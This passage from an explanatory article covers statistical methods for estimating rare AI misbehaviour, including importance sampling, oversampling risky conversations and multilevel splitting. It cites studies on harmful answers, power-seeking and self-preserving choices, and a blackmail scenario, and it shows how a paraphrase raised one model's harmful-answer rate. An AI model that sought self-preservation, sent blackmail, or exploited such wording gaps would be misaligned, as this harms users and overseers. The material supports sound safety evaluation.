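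A simpler forecast, which assumed all the scores followed a bell curve, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It was too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. Underestimating less often is an advantage in safety work, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different system prompts. The forecasts for the worst system prompt were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points when no test prompt had made the bad answer more likely than the good one, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

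Measuring elicitation probabilities requires either the model's own token probabilities or many replies to every prompt. Most of the experiments used token probabilities for one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other wording of the same instructions. With ordinary API access, sampling 100 replies to each of 1,000 prompts means 100,000 replies per model. The method also assumes that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same source, so it can't account for attackers who change their approach.

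A researcher could give two developers' models the same prompts and compare the forecasts for each. The best evidence on how well such comparisons work is an experiment in which researchers forecast which of two Claude models would write the more effective attack prompt on a fixed budget. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. When the true probabilities differed by more than a hundredfold, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. A forecast that one developer's model is five times as risky as another's is therefore very weak evidence, especially since the method doesn't yet provide uncertainty intervals.

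### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* makes misbehavior more common during the test and then corrects the count. Researchers alter the model so that it misbehaves often, collect its replies, and give each one a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimated rate is

(1/n) × the sum, over all misbehaving replies, of [probability under the original model / probability under the altered model]

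where n is the total number of replies, including the clean ones.

Take a model that can misbehave with only two replies, A and B.

| Reply | Original model | Altered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 in 100,000 | 10% | 0.0006 |
| B | 4 in 100,000 | 20% | 0.0002 |

The original model's misbehavior rate is 10 in 100,000, so 500 ordinary runs would show no misbehavior about 95% of the time. In 500 runs of the altered model, A should appear about 50 times and B about 100 times. With those counts, the estimate is (50 × 0.0006 + 100 × 0.0002)/500 = 0.0001, which is the correct rate. The estimate's typical error is about 8% of the rate. Ordinary sampling would need about 1.5 million runs to be as precise.

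The method is unreliable if the altered model rarely produces a kind of misbehavior that the original is prone to. Suppose there is also a reply C, with a chance of 5 in 100,000 under the original model and 1 in 10,000 under the altered one. The true rate is now 15 in 100,000. In about 95% of studies with 500 runs, C would never appear and the estimate would be about 10 in 100,000. If C did appear once, its weight of 0.5 would raise the estimate to about 110 in 100,000. The estimate is right on average over many studies, but any single study's estimate would probably be too low, and nothing in its data would reveal the problem.

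*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes altered versions of five small open models. To make them, the researchers compared each model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then added the difference to its activity as it generated text. To keep the importance weights from becoming extreme, they mixed the altered model with the original or switched back to the original after the first few tokens.

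Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used a tenth to a twentieth as many replies. The reduction was much smaller than in the two-reply example because real misbehavior can take countless forms. The researchers checked the method against 10,000 ordinary replies per prompt, so its accuracy for rates far below 1 in 10,000 is mostly untested.

The same study shows that the number of replies can change which developer's model looks safer. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they answered each request once, always picking the most likely token. With 10,000 random replies to each request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. Llama's rate was lower than Qwen's up to about 1,000 replies per request and higher after that.

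The wording of the request mattered even more. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated 5-in-a-trillion chance of giving a harmful answer when asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. For a paraphrase that asked for ways to "belittle" someone, the chance was about 1 in 670. A very low rate for one wording is therefore almost no evidence of how the model will answer the next user, who may word the request differently. To address this, Angell and colleagues estimated rates for thousands of paraphrases and used them to predict the highest rate among paraphrases they had set aside.

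Altering a model in this way requires its weights, so outsiders can use the method to compare two open models, but not Claude with GPT. Anthropic and OpenAI could each apply it to their own models, but the results would be comparable only if both companies used the same prompts and judge. The researchers tested only single replies by models that don't reason before answering, so the method is unproven for agents.

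Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, estimate the probability of a rare behavior without building an altered model. They cut a reply at a random point, have the original model rewrite the rest, and tend to keep the new version if it is closer to the rare behavior. They repeat this with that preference set to several strengths, then combine the results to get the probability. So far they have shown the method only on a tiny model that writes children's stories, where the rare event was a story that is hard to read.

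Nazeri and colleagues' guaranteed minimums also depend on the model's internals. They are also hard to compare between models, because a higher minimum for one model may only mean that the search for harmful replies went better.

### Oversampling risky conversations

Researchers can also oversample the conversations instead of altering the model. This works through an ordinary API, and Williams and colleagues suggest it as a future extension of deployment simulation.

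Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 in 100,000 WildChat conversations, and 90% of those cases come from the riskiest 1% of conversations. WildChat has a million conversations, so the riskiest 1% is 10,000. Running the model on those 10,000 would find about nine cases, compared with an average of 0.1 in a random 10,000. Dividing nine by the full million gives an estimated rate of 0.9 in 100,000, which is slightly low because it excludes cases from the other 99% of conversations.

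Researchers could use the same test to compare two developers' models. If one model misbehaved in nine conversations, the other would have to misbehave in at most one for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. To avoid bias from scenarios tuned to particular models, the researchers would have to choose the risky conversations without using any model's replies.

### Reaching rare behavior in stages

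Importance sampling can also return zero if even the altered search finds no misbehavior. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that this often happens when searching for prompts that trigger a very rare token. Their alternative is *multilevel splitting*, which breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones and multiplies the probabilities.

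*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used splitting to estimate how often commercial models write extremely long replies, which waste computing power. The calculation for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort went as follows.

1. They ran 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the replies had at least 492 tokens.
2. They made small random changes to the prompts behind those replies and kept only versions that still produced at least 492 tokens. The longest tenth of the new replies had at least 1,022.
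3. They repeated this from 1,022 tokens, and the longest tenth had at least 2,243.
4. They repeated it from 2,243 tokens, and 23.3% of the replies reached the target of 6,000.

The estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or about 0.023%. The estimate used 3,700 replies. Ordinary sampling with the same number of replies would produce, on average, fewer than one that reached the target.

This method needs only prompts and replies, so it can compare closed models from different developers. With a target of 20,000 tokens, the rate was 1.31% for GPT-5.4 and 0.034% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, both at high effort. A safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts sent to Claude, which explains part of the gap. If blocked prompts counted as short replies, leaving them out would raise Claude's rate to about 0.12%, still roughly a tenth of GPT-5.4's.

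The gap is probably real for these prompts, but they are 40-token strings generated using a small model's internal geometry, and few users would type anything like them. Eshra and colleagues say that their rates don't estimate rates in deployment. The rates also depend heavily on the choice of small model. With one, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning fell into endless repetition on 5.7% of prompts and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B on 5.0%. With another, the rates were 0.61% and 0.09%, about a sevenfold difference.

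Splitting also needs a measure that rises gradually toward the rare event. Reply length increases gradually, but a model either sends a blackmail email or doesn't. Researchers would need to score how close a run without blackmail came to it, and a poor score would direct the search toward alarming language instead of harmful actions.

Estimation methods can also err in opposite directions. In Parulekar and Liu's tests on very small models, splitting was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but another method, which tended to overestimate, did better when underestimates counted more. If one developer used splitting and another used the other method, their models could appear to differ even if the underlying rates were identical.
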